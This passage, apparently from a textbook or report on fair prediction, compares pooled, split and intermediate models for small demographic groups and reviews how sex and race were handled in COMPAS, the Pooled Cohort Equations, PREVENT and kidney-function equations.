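Approximate tests can also give too many false positives in small groups. In simulated groups of 25 patients where the models did not truly differ, Adu Bonsu's procedure detected a difference 61% of the time. The approximation was more accurate in groups of around 200. For smaller groups, an exact test is safer where one exists, though it will miss many real differences.

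### Deciding without a clear result

Most small groups will have a result that neither shows harm nor rules it out. The auditor should report a range for the difference, not only "not significant". In the McNemar example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points worse. The result did not meet the corrected threshold for harm, but nothing in the data favors the group's own model, and a hospital would be unwise to adopt it.

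For the group with counts of 20 and 25, the interval runs from 3.6 points better to 1.6 points worse. If the smallest difference that matters is 2 points, the hospital has reasonable evidence against a harm of that size, even though it can't prove a gain. It could adopt the group's own model if it has other reasons to expect an improvement. The group of 20 is too small to rule out anything except extreme differences. Roy and colleagues recommend printing the smallest detectable difference next to each result, so readers can tell a reassuring result from an uninformative one.

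More data is the best remedy, and collecting it can cost less than expected. McNemar's test uses only the people on whom the two models disagree, so a hospital can run both models on patients without confirmed diagnoses and pay for a biopsy or expert review only where the predictions differ. If the models disagree on 9% of patients, a test on 1,100 patients needs about 100 confirmed diagnoses. This gives the difference between the two error rates, but not the error rates themselves.

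The hospital can also run the group's own model in the background while doctors continue to use the pooled one. If 100 members of the group come in each month, it will have data on 1,100 after 11 months. It should fix the sample size in advance, because testing every month and stopping at the first significant result raises the rate of false alarms.

When more data won't arrive soon, Adu Bonsu suggests either restricting the model's use or temporarily relying on shrinkage, which pulls a small group's estimate toward the average for similar groups. Suppose a group of 30 appears to be 8 points worse off with its own model, while similar groups are 1 point worse off on average. With 9% disagreement, the group's estimate has a standard error of about 5.5 points. If true differences between groups typically vary by 2 points, shrinkage gives the group's own result a weight of 12% and reduces the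 estimated loss to 1.8 points. This is a better guess for a typical group, but it would hide a real 8-point loss in an unusual one. A hospital shouldn't use shrinkage to clear a model that has performed badly on the few group members it could test.

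## Methods between one shared model and separate models

A hospital with little data on a group has options between a model trained on everyone and a model trained on that group alone. It can give other people's data less weight, pull the group's estimates toward everyone else's, split the data by some attributes but not others, or combine several models into one predictor. Any of these can give a small group a lower error than either extreme, but few guarantee that no group will have a higher error than under the pooled model.

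### Giving other people's data less weight

Dwork and colleagues train a model for each group on everyone's data, but multiply the mistakes on people outside the group by a weight θ between 0 and 1. If the data include n_g members of group g and n_o other people, the procedure chooses the model that minimizes

n_g · (training error in g) + θ · n_o · (training error among everyone else)

Setting θ = 0 gives a split model, and θ = 1 gives the pooled model. With θ = 0.05, twenty outsiders count as much as one member. This is a simple kind of transfer learning, which uses data from one population to improve predictions in another.

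Giving data from outside the group an intermediate weight helps most when the separate and pooled models are equally accurate. In the earlier example of estimating average blood pressure for a group of 50 among 1,000 patients, the group's own average and the pooled average both have a typical error of 2.1 mmHg at the break-even point. Giving each patient outside the group about a twentieth of the weight of a patient in the group lowers the typical error to 1.5 mmHg.

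For classifiers, the benefit depends on whether the same models do well in both groups. Let Δ be the most by which one model's lead over another can differ between groups. If model 1 beats model 2 by 6 percentage points among men and by 2 among women, for example, the lead differs by 4 points. Two groups can have very different error rates and still have a small Δ, as long as they rank the models in much the same way. In slightly simplified form, Dwork and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − α, the trained model's true error in the group exceeds that of the group's best model by at most

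[√(2 · (n_g + θ²·n_o) · ln(2|H|/α)) + θ·n_o·Δ] ÷ (n_g + θ·n_o)

where |H| is the number of models in the class. The square root measures noise, and the term with Δ measures the bias from other people's data. The table applies the formula to a group of 500 among 10,000 people, with 1,000 models and 95% confidence. The limits are in percentage points.

| Δ | Limit, own data only | Limit, pooled | Best θ | Limit at best θ |
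|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20.6 | 6.5 | 0.69 | 6.5 |
| 10 points | 20.6 | 14.1 | 0.26 | 13.6 |
| 20 points | 20.6 | 23.6 | 0.02 | 20.5 |

By this measure, the best weight barely improves on the better of the two extremes. The gain was larger for blood pressure because squared error is the sum of squared bias and squared noise, which favors an intermediate weight, while the bound adds bias and noise directly. Under the formula, borrowing stops helping once the group has at least 2·ln(2|H|/α)/Δ² members, or about 2,100 if Δ is 10 points, because the best weight is then zero.

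Nobody knows Δ in practice, so Dwork and colleagues chose the weight θ by cross-validation in their experiments. For each weight, they trained on four fifths of the data, measured the error on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. They tried weights of 0, 1/1024, 1/512 and so on up to 1, and kept the one with the lowest error. They fit least-squares regressions to about 45 public datasets, with stand-in groups of 100 to 10,000 examples.

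Separate models with borrowed data beat a group-blind model on many of the datasets and did worse on far fewer. Without borrowed data, coupled models clearly beat separate ones on a number of datasets. But the experiments measured the average of the two groups' losses, which can fall while one group's loss rises. Ustun and colleagues point out that the same experiments show the method can still cause harm.

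The theorem doesn't rule out the trained model doing worse on the group than the pooled model, because it compares the trained model only with the group's best model. Cross-validation includes the pooled model as an option (θ = 1), but it can easily pick the wrong weight when the data contain few group members. The method also gives everyone outside the group the same weight, so a model for older women would weight data from young men as heavily as data from older men, even if only the older men resembled the women.

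### Shrinking estimates toward a common average

Shrinkage combines finished estimates instead of raw data. It moves each group's own estimate part of the way toward the average for all groups. A rule that goes back to the statistician Charles Stein chooses how far from the data. For k groups whose own averages all have a standard error of s, each estimate moves toward the overall average by the fraction

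(k − 3)·s² ÷ (sum of squared differences between the groups' averages and the overall average)

The fraction is large if the groups' averages differ by little more than chance would produce. With four or more groups and normally distributed errors, the total expected squared error is lower than if every group kept its own average, whatever the true averages are.

That guarantee covers the total, so it doesn't protect each group. Suppose ten groups have average blood pressures measured with a standard error of 2 mmHg. Nine have a true average of 130 and the tenth has 136. On typical data the rule moves each estimate about 40% of the way toward the overall average, which is near 130.6. The table gives the expected squared errors when that fraction is fixed at 40%, with and without a limit on how far an estimate can move.

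| | Own average | Moved 40% | Moved 40%, but at most 1 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine similar groups | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| The unusual group | 4.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Total for all ten | 40.0 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

Shrinkage nearly halves the total error but increases the unusual group's error by about 60%. A hospital that looked only at the total error would conclude that shrinkage had worked well.

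In the early 1970s, the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed following Stein's rule but never letting an estimate move more than a set distance from the group's own average. In the example, a limit of 1 mmHg keeps almost 90% of the reduction in total error and removes two thirds of the harm to the unusual group. With a fixed fraction, that group's expected squared error can't exceed 4 + 1² = 5, however unusual the group is. A tighter limit protects unusual groups better but reduces total error less.

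The limit keeps a group's estimate close to the group's own average, so it protects against too much pooling but not against careless splitting. Staying close to that average helps little if it is based on only a handful of patients.

A developer can also apply shrinkage to a predictive model by adding a penalty to the training loss for the distance between a group's weights and the pooled model's weights. A heavy penalty gives almost the pooled model, and no penalty gives a split model. A penalty that works well for most groups can still hold an unusual group's weights too close to the pooled model's.

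### Letting the data choose the splits

A hospital that records age, sex and HIV status also has to decide which of them to split on. Splitting on all three leaves some groups very small. Splitting on sex alone can harm a smaller group within one sex, such as older women. Ustun and colleagues let the data decide, with a procedure that grows a tree of groups and then discards the versions that seem to harm someone:

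1. Train the pooled model. The tree starts with everyone in a single leaf.
2. For each leaf, list the attributes that the tree has not yet used there. Drop any that would create a group too small to train on, such as one with fewer people than features.
3. For each remaining attribute, train one model per resulting group, using only the people in that leaf.
4. Give each possible split a score, and make the split with the lowest score.
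5. Save the tree and return to step 2, until no split is possible.
6. Test every saved tree on people held back from training. Discard it if any of the smallest groups does significantly worse with its assigned model than with the pooled model or another model in the tree.
7. From the remaining trees, keep the one with the lowest cost, such as the error of the worst-off group.

The finished tree can be uneven. Young men and older men might each have their own model while all women share one.

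The score in step 4 is an upper limit on the probability that a group would do better with some other model. For each comparison, a group of n_g people whose training error differs by ε between the two models adds 4·exp(−n_g·ε²/2). A group of 500 adds 0.33 if the difference is 10 percentage points and 0.0002 if it is 20. At 5 points it adds 2.1, which is too large to be a probability but still helps to rank the splits. Because the formula squares the difference, a loss lowers the score as much as a gain of the same size. Losses can occur even on the training data when several small groups share a model, so step 6 has to test for them.

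That test is the exact McNemar test described earlier, corrected for the number of comparisons, so the procedure keeps a split unless the evidence against it is very strong.

Ustun and colleagues tested the procedure on held-out people in five datasets and compared it with training a separate logistic regression for each of the smallest groups. They ran two versions of the tree, one using logistic regression and the other minimizing the error rate directly. A violation in the table is a comparison in which a group did significantly worse, at the 10% level, than it would have with the pooled model or another group's model.

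| Prediction | People | Groups | Violations, separate logistic regressions | Violations, tree with logistic regression | Violations, tree with direct minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49,440 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sleep apnea | 3,016 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rearrest | 7,168 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Lung cancer | 62,916 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 10,960 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

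Separate logistic regressions had violations on three of the five datasets, and also on three when the developer split on only one attribute. Zafar and colleagues' method had violations on four when it used every attribute.

The tree itself seems to explain little of why the last column has no violations. With logistic regression, the tree had five violations across four datasets, as many as the separate logistic regressions had in total. Direct minimization removed them, which fits the earlier finding that surrogate losses can harm a group even on its own training data. The counts are also small. With 12 groups and 12 models, or 144 comparisons, one violation at the 10% level could easily be chance.

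The tree with direct minimization used nine models for the 12 income groups, six for the six groups in the violent crime data, and only two for the six sleep apnea groups. Even with two models, one apnea group gained 30.8 percentage points over the pooled model, while the largest gain with six separate logistic regressions was 13.7 points. On the rearrest data, neither the tree nor splitting on one attribute with logistic regression produced violations. The largest gain for any group was 2.2 points with the tree and 7.7 points with the split, but Ustun and colleagues picked the split attribute for its accuracy on the test data.

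The accuracy gap between the best-off and worst-off groups narrowed on three datasets and widened on two, which the no-harm conditions allow.

### One predictor for many overlapping groups

The methods described so far assign each person one model. This is awkward when a hospital cares about overlapping groups, such as patients with diabetes and patients over 65. A 70-year-old with diabetes belongs to both, and the best models for the two groups may give that patient different predictions.

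Multi-group learning asks for a single predictor f that does nearly as well on every listed group as the best model in the class does on that group:

R_g(f) ≤ min over h in H of R_g(h) + ε, for every group g

Here the features determine which groups a person belongs to, so the predictor can use group membership. The pooled model is in H, so a predictor that meets the condition satisfies rationality to within ε, and no group would gain more than ε from another group's model. The condition also goes beyond non-maleficence, because it compares the predictor's performance on each group with that of the best model in H for that group.

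Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, give an example in which different models work best for two overlapping groups. In this version, the only models are "yes for everyone" and "no for everyone", and the three sets of patients (those in only the first group, only the second, or both) are equally large.

| Patients | Share who are ill |
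|---|---|
| Diabetes, 65 or under | 50% |
| Diabetes, over 65 | 67% |
| No diabetes, over 65 | 0% |

The best model for patients with diabetes always predicts "yes" and has an error rate of 42%. The best model for patients over 65 always predicts "no" and has an error rate of 33%. Neither model suits both groups, but a predictor outside the class does. It predicts "yes" for everyone with diabetes and "no" for everyone else, and its error rate is 42% for patients with diabetes and 17% for patients over 65.

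Some predictor always meets the condition, because one that gives the best answer for every combination of features is at least as accurate in every group as any model in H. Such a predictor is hard to learn from limited data.

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) traces the formal problem to Rothblum and Yona, who posed it in 2021 and showed that the data required grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups. In 2022, Tosh and Hsu reduced it to learning with sleeping experts. Each expert is a model paired with a group, and it is awake only for people in that group. The experts attached to "diabetes" and "over 65" are all awake for the 70-year-old with diabetes, but only those attached to "diabetes" are awake for a 40-year-old with diabetes.

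The algorithm goes through the training data one person at a time. It predicts by a weighted vote of the experts that are awake. Once the true answer is revealed, it raises the weights of experts that did better than the vote and lowers the weights of those that did worse. Experts that are asleep keep their weights. For a new patient, the algorithm averages the votes that the weights from each round would have produced. When experts disagree on the overlap, the prediction therefore follows those with the better record.

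The resulting predictor is usually partly random, so the same patient could get different answers on different days. Okoroafor shows how to remove the randomness without much more data, if a computer can put the possible inputs in order, as it can with lists of numbers.

### Guarantees without a perfect model

In most medical problems, no model is perfect for any group, because patients with the same features have different outcomes. In that case, Tosh and Hsu's guarantee for a group with n_g members has a margin that grows in proportion to

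√(ln(number of models × number of groups) ÷ n_g)

A group of 100 therefore has a margin ten times as wide as that of a group of 10,000 in the same dataset. The number of groups matters much less. With 1,000 models, going from 10 groups to 1,000 widens the margin by only about 22%, if the groups stay the same size.

Fitting a separate model to every exact combination of groups is simpler but can waste a lot of data. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example analogous to 100 clinics. Each group contains the patients of all clinics but one, or 99% of all patients. The exact combinations are the single clinics, so each model is trained on only 1% of the data, even though the same model is best for every clinic. The error margin can then grow with the square root of the number of groups, a factor of 10 here. With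 sleeping experts, it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, a factor of about 2.

No method can entirely avoid that smaller penalty. Sun and colleagues prove this using populations in which the outcome depends slightly on one of many yes-or-no attributes, and the groups are the people who have or lack each attribute. The learner doesn't know which attribute matters. With more attributes, more of them seem to matter by chance, so every method needs more data to identify the one that does. A hospital that adds groups to its list therefore weakens the guarantee for all of them, though only slightly.

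The earlier algorithm has to store a weight for every pair of a group and a model, which is impossible for large or infinite classes. Okoroafor's algorithm instead calls an ordinary optimization routine that finds the best pair for weighted data. It needs roughly (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, where d_G is the VC dimension of the groups and d_H that of the models. A matching lower bound shows that, under mild conditions, no method can solve this version of the problem with many fewer examples.

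This version measures errors as a share of the whole population, which makes the guarantee weak for small groups. To guarantee a group a given margin, the data needed grows with 1/(the group's share)². For a group that makes up 5% of patients, this multiplies the data needed by 400, whereas training on that group alone would multiply it by 20. The routine can also be hard to build, since finding the best pair of group and model is NP-hard in general, even when finding each separately is easy.

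Both problems largely disappear if each person belongs to only a few groups. With three yes-or-no attributes, a hospital can define 27 groups by fixing the value of any number of them, but each patient belongs to only eight. Okoroafor's algorithm for this case finds the groups that are large enough to matter, trains one model on each, and combines the models with sleeping experts. The penalty for a group with a 5% share is then back to a factor of 20. A hospital could do something close to this with ordinary software by training one model for everyone, one for women, one for older patients and one for older women, then weighting each by its past performance.

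Sun and colleagues show that for some groups the margin can shrink in proportion to 1/n_g instead of 1/√n_g, so four times as many people cut it to a quarter instead of a half. One sufficient condition is that the class contains the best possible rule for the group and nobody's risk is close to one half. The artificial symptom data meet this condition, because every risk there is about one third or two thirds and the sixteen rules include the best one for each group. The same algorithm gets the faster rate for groups that meet the condition and the slower rate for the rest, without being told in advance which groups meet it.

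The formulas omit the constants or bound them only loosely, so a hospital can't use them to calculate how accurate its predictor will be for 200 older women. It would still have to test the predictor on held-out patients. The benchmark is also only as accurate as the best classifier in the class. If every linear classifier is wrong for 40% of a group, a predictor can match the linear benchmark and still be wrong for 40% of that group.

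### Guarantees with a perfect model for each group

Stronger results hold if each group has a model in the class that makes no mistakes on it, even if that model differs between groups. In the earlier example, where a symptom indicates disease in one group and health in the other, each group has a perfect linear classifier, but no single linear classifier is perfect for both.

In January 2026, Ardeshir and colleagues showed that empirical risk minimization works well under this assumption. The learner considers every rule that matches some model in H on each group, and chooses one that makes no mistakes on the training data. This collection of rules can be so flexible that the usual theory gives no guarantee for it. But within any one group, each rule behaves like a model in H, which is enough to limit overfitting there.

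For a group chosen before training, the bound on its error rate is, in simplified form,

4 · [ln(number of labelings that H can produce on 2n people) + ln(4/α)] ÷ (n × the group's share)

With a VC dimension of 10, 95% confidence and a group that makes up a tenth of the data, the bound is 35% for 10,000 people in total and 4.5% for 100,000, a nearly eightfold reduction. Without perfect models, the same increase in data would reduce the margin about threefold.

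But finding such a rule can be very hard. The models for different groups have to agree wherever the groups overlap, and Ardeshir and colleagues prove that checking whether a consistent choice of models exists is NP-hard, even when there are few groups and finding a perfect model for each is easy. They suggest avoiding the problem by training one model per group and using a sleeping experts algorithm to resolve disagreements, which is fast when the number of groups is manageable.

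*A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, March 2026) reduced the data requirement further. For a new patient, the method lists every labeling the assumption allows for the training patients and the new patient together. If the known labels leave only one possible label for the new patient, the method predicts it. If both labels are possible, it breaks the tie with a plan based on the features alone. A linear program sets the plan so that, whichever labeling is true, errors on ties stay within a separate limit for each group.

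For a group chosen in advance, the expected error rate is at most d ÷ ((n + 1) × the group's share), where d is the VC dimension of the models within that group. With the same figures as before and 10,000 people, this bound is 1%. It is lower than 35% partly because it limits the average error over possible training samples, while the 35% bound has to hold for 95% of them. The list of labelings can be enormous, which makes the method hard to use on real data.

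The guarantee is weaker if it has to hold for whichever group turns out worst. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in some cases, the error of any method must then be larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. An auditor who looks through all the results and picks the worst group needs this weaker guarantee, but the first one is enough if the auditor names the group, such as older women, before training.

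These results apply to problems where the features determine the label, such as classifying clear images with reliable labels, but they provide little evidence about predicting which patients will die in intensive care.

### Neural networks with an expert for each group

Giving each group its own final classifier changes only the last step of a neural network. Tan and colleagues argue that this often isn't enough, because the network's representations (the lists of numbers it converts images into) don't separate the groups. They also warn that separate classifiers can do worse than the pooled model when the groups' images are similar.

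Their method, FairSDE, trains one network on everyone but pushes the groups' representations apart. It does this with three additions to the training loss:

- One rewards representations from which a second, small network can tell which group the patient belongs to.
- Another places a center for every combination of group and diagnosis, such as "older patients with a malignant lesion", and pulls each patient's representation toward the right center.
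- The last pushes representations away from the centers and patients of other groups and diagnoses, and pulls together patients who share both.

This is the opposite of a common approach to fairness, which tries to remove group information from the representation. After this training, each group gets its own linear classifier. Tan and colleagues call a group's representation and classifier together a demographic expert.

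The experts have no built-in protection against overfitting in small groups, so a final step chooses between each expert and the pooled model. One version of this step picks whichever is more accurate for the group on a validation set of patients held back for such choices, similar to the best-of-three assignment for patients with kidney injury. The other version, described earlier, also tries to narrow the accuracy gap. A solution always exists because every group can use the pooled model.

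Tan and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on skin lesions, chest X-rays, eye scans for glaucoma and two sets of face photographs. They report that it consistently improved fairness without harming any group.

The constraint holds exactly on the validation set but only approximately for new patients. Suppose a group has 100 validation patients, the two models disagree on 9% of the group, and the expert is truly 3 percentage points worse than the pooled model. There is about a 20% chance that the expert will look at least as good on the validation set. The selection step is therefore most reliable for large groups, which need it least. Tan and colleagues also assume that new patients resemble the validation patients, which may not be true at another hospital.

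### Groups that an algorithm forms

Selective experts require a recorded group for every patient. Cai and colleagues' demographic-agnostic method instead learns the groups from people's features, along with a classifier for each group. According to Tan and colleagues, this method and several related ones were tested mainly on simple tables of data, such as income and criminal records, so the results provide little evidence about medical images.

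Learned groups can be more useful than demographic ones. If a disease has mild and severe forms that need different prediction rules, and both occur in men and women, splitting by severity will help more than splitting by sex.

But a rule that assigns people to groups by their features and then applies that group's classifier still predicts from the features alone. It is in effect a richer pooled model, so the earlier limits on pooled models apply to it. In the artificial symptom data, A or B will have an error rate of at least 50% no matter how the algorithm groups people by symptoms.

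A learned group can gain accuracy overall while the women in it lose accuracy, so a hospital still needs patients' sex and age for at least a test sample.

### Matching the method to the situation

The table lists situations in which each method is a reasonable first choice. Every method still needs testing on held-out members of each group.

| Situation | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Groups have similar features and similar risks | Pooled model | Missing a difference in a small group |
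| Same features, different risks, and plenty of data on every group | Separate models | A training loss that doesn't match the error rate |
| One small group that probably resembles the others | Down-weighting | Choosing the weight from too few people |
| Many small groups, each needing an average or a rate | Shrinkage with a limit | Extra error for an unusual group |
| Several attributes, few features and thousands of people | Recursive tree with direct minimization | Losses too small for the test to detect |
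| Many overlapping groups | Multi-group learning | Wide margins for small groups |
| Medical images with recorded groups | Selective demographic experts | Choosing the wrong model from a small validation set |
| No recorded groups | Learned groups | Unseen harm to women, older patients or others |

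## Race and sex in real risk scores, and what the law allows

Courts and medical societies have had to decide whether the risk scores they use should depend on race or sex. They have mostly kept sex, while American medicine has recently been dropping race. Employers and lenders have much less choice under the law.

### Women's scores for reoffending

A recidivism score estimates how likely someone is to commit another offense. Men reoffend more often than women on average, so a score that ignores sex will tend to be too high for women unless its other inputs account for the difference.

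Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarizes a 2016 study of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a score for people under federal supervision. The score predicted new arrests well for both sexes but overestimated women's likelihood of reoffending. *Comparing meters to yards*, which analyzes data on 241,596 young people in 10 states, notes that risk tools for young people described as gender-neutral also frequently put girls in too high a risk category.

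In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel examine scores from Broward County, Florida, produced by COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates people's risk from 1 to 10. They report that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. If a judge applied one cut-off to both sexes, some women would count as high-risk while men with the same chance of reoffending would not.

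The difference was about two points across the whole scale, so a coupled model could remove most of it by subtracting a fixed amount from every woman's score.

### How a court treated sex in COMPAS

In *State v. Loomis* (2016; republished by California Courts, 2024), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of sex in COMPAS. Eric Loomis argued that the sentencing judge had violated his right to due process by considering a score that took gender into account.

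The COMPAS formula was a trade secret, and the two sides disagreed about how it used gender. Loomis contended that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that men and women got the same assessment, and that officials then compared each person with a reference group of the same sex. If so, COMPAS worked much like a coupled model with a different cut-off for each sex. Loomis objected to using gender in either way.

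The court sided with the state. It reasoned that a tool that doesn't distinguish between men and women will misclassify both, and that using gender "promotes accuracy" to the benefit of the justice system and defendants alike. This is close to the argument for fair use, but it applies better to women than to men. A woman gains from a correction that lowers her score, but a man whose score rises gets a more accurate prediction that may lead to a harsher sentence, much like a loan applicant who is accurately refused. The legal scholar Sonja Starr, whom the court cites, points out that a tool that includes gender will always score men higher than otherwise identical women.

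The ruling is also limited to due process. Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma had statistics on young men's drinking, but the Supreme Court held that loose generalizations about groups could not justify the law. That case concerned equal protection, however, and Loomis hadn't brought such a claim. The Wisconsin court also found no proof that the sentencing judge had relied on gender.

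Judges in Wisconsin may not treat a COMPAS score as the deciding factor. The report they receive must warn them that some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that the tool needs regular adjustment as populations change. The court accepted a correction for sex but treated possible errors related to race as a reason for caution.

### Four equations for heart disease

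The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke within 10 years. American doctors have used them since 2013 to decide whom to offer statins, usually discussing the drugs once the risk reaches 7.5%. They are split models, with separate equations for Black women, White women, Black men and White men. "Pooled" refers to the combining of data from several long-running studies.

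*Assessing Cardiovascular Risk* (2013), the report of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's (NHLBI) expert group, explains that the experts wanted to include African Americans because most earlier scores came from overwhelmingly White samples. They split the equations because event rates were known to differ by race and the effects of risk factors might differ too. They were trying to give each group a more accurate model, but the groups had very unequal amounts of data. The last two columns of the table come from counting the weights in the published equations.

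| Group | People | Heart attacks, strokes and related deaths | Weights in the equation | Events per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 11,240 | 902 | 11 | 82 |
| White men | 9,098 | 1,259 | 10 | 126 |
| Black women | 2,641 | 290 | 10 | 29 |
| Black men | 1,647 | 238 | 7 | 34 |

The experts tested the equations by repeatedly fitting them to nine tenths of the data and checking them on the rest. The results varied most for Black men, the group with the fewest people and events.

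*Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations* (Yadlowsky, Hayward and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 46-year-old man who smokes and has high cholesterol. His risk according to the equations is 10.9% if he is White and 6.7% if he is Black, although earlier research suggests that Black adults generally have a somewhat higher risk.

Most of this gap comes from how the two equations weight smoking. For White men, smoking adds 7.837 − 1.795·ln(age) to the score, which at age 46 multiplies the rate of events by about 2.6. For Black men, it adds 0.549 at every age, which multiplies the rate by about 1.7. If the same man didn't smoke, his estimated risk would be 4.3% with the equation for White men and 3.9% with the one for Black men.

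The experts had let a risk factor's effect vary with age only where the statistical evidence was strong enough. For smoking, the evidence met that standard in White men but not in Black men. Smoking may be less dangerous for middle-aged Black men than for White men of the same age, or 238 events may have been too few to show that its effect varies with age.

### What went wrong for Black adults

Yadlowsky and colleagues applied the 2013 equations to a national survey and recalculated each Black adult's risk as if that person were White. They called an estimate extreme if it was less than 70% or more than 250% of the White estimate, a range based on observed differences in risk. Estimates were extreme for 33% of eligible Black adults, or 3.9 million people. The effect on treatment was smaller, since the choice of equation moved the estimate across the 7.5% treatment threshold for 3.4% of eligible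 Black adults.

Vasan and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Differences in estimates for 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease*, compared the equations on about 60,000 hypothetical combinations of risk factors. The table shows how many combinations had risk estimates on opposite sides of 7.5% under the Black and White equations.

| | Only the Black estimate is above 7.5% | Only the White estimate is above 7.5% |
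|---|---|---|
| Men (30,565 combinations) | 6,357 | 391 |
| Women (29,515 combinations) | 6,543 | 318 |

In the most extreme case, a 40-year-old woman with diabetes and treated high blood pressure had a predicted risk of 29.9% if she was Black and 3.2% if she was White. Vasan and van den Heuvel consider differences this large biologically implausible on the basis of race alone. But the analysis counts combinations of risk factors, many of them rare, so it shows how far the equations can diverge but not how often patients are affected.

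Apart from the problem of small samples, the 2013 equations overestimated risk by an average of 20% across risk groups. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, a study of US veterans, found overestimates for both sexes and both races. The equations put 18.6% of White men and 13.6% of Black men above the threshold for potential statin eligibility, while a model fitted to the veterans' own data put them below it. Some of the original data came from people born early in the twentieth century, so a change in the population is a likely cause of the overestimates.

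### Fewer equations and newer data

Yadlowsky and colleagues tried two repairs using data on 26,689 people. The first kept the four equations and the original method but replaced the oldest data. The second used the same new data to fit one equation for men and one for women. In either equation, race could add a fixed amount or change the effect of another risk factor, but only where cross-validation supported it. The procedure also penalized large weights, making it a compromise between coupled and separate models.

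They tested all three versions on people whose data were not used in the new fits. The table gives each version's calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when the version overestimates risk.

| Group | Held-back people | 2013 equations | Four equations, new data | Two equations, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 944 | 0.73 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| White women | 2,051 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 1.08 |
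| Black men | 623 | 0.72 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| White men | 1,715 | 0.94 | 1.31 | 1.10 |

With new data, the two equations had values closer to 1 than the four new equations did for every group except Black men. They were the only version to pass a formal calibration test in all four groups, and they ranked patients about as well as the four. They also gave fewer implausible estimates. With the four equations, 1.4% of Black adults had an extreme estimate that crossed the treatment threshold because of race, compared with less than 1% with the two.

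This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting by race. The two equations also used a different type of regression, because the data violated an assumption of the original one. White men and women, who had plenty of data, gained at least as much in calibration as Black women did, so overfitting in a small group can't explain the whole improvement. The best evidence against the four equations is the implausible estimates they gave for individual Black patients. The average results by group are more mixed.

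A study of 5,301 Black adults in Jackson, Mississippi, also found that a separate risk calculator for Black adults may not be necessary, according to I.M. Matters' *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction models appear to work in black adults* (2016).

### Why PREVENT kept sex and dropped race

In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, which have separate versions for men and women but don't use race. Their developers fitted them to data from 3,281,919 people, according to *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* gives the Black share as 13%, which is roughly 427,000 people, or about 100 times as many as the experts of 2013 had data on. By 2023, a lack of data was no longer a strong reason against separate equations for Black adults.

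Khan (2023), in *Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Incorporating CKM Health*, explains that the developers had other reasons for excluding race, which they decided to do before fitting any model. They regarded race as a social category that stands in for people's varied experiences, including racism. Including it could suggest that Black patients' higher risk is biological and can't be changed, and could lead doctors to treat patients differently by race. They kept sex because it is an important predictor of heart disease. The equations can also account for deprivation in a patient's zip code, although Khan calls this only a first step toward measuring the social causes of risk.

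Khan also warns that equations without race could underestimate risk in disadvantaged groups, who may already be less likely to get the drugs they need. The developers therefore checked calibration by race. The slope for Black people was 1.11, which suggests at most a modest underestimate, but its interval ran from 0.79 to 1.24.

*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) tested the equations on 361,778 primary care patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic. PREVENT predicted heart attacks and strokes better than the 2013 equations, overall and within racial and ethnic groups. This supports the new equations as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of removing race, because PREVENT also uses newer data and additional predictors such as kidney function.

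Some groups still get less accurate estimates. *PREVENT Equation Performance* reports a calibration ratio, ideally 1, of 0.84 for White patients, 1.06 for Filipino patients and 1.39 for Korean patients. The equations err in opposite directions for White and Korean patients, although they rank patients within each group about equally well. We would expect this pattern if the groups had different levels of risk that the shared inputs didn't capture. A fixed adjustment for each group would correct much of the error, but it would bring ethnicity back into the score.

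### Removing race from kidney function

The effect of removing race is clearer for kidney function, because it can be measured directly. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Lesley Inker and colleagues developed a replacement without race in 2021 and compared several versions with measured kidney function. The table gives the median errors in the standard unit, milliliters per minute per 1.73 square meters of body surface.

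| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier nearly doubled the size of the typical error for Black patients. The other weights in the 2009 equation had been fitted with the multiplier included. Removing an input from a finished model therefore differs from training a pooled model without it.

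Refitting the equation without race barely reduced the size of the error for Black patients, but it reversed the direction. For everyone else, the error grew from 0.5 to 3.9. The case for the change therefore depends on which errors do more damage.

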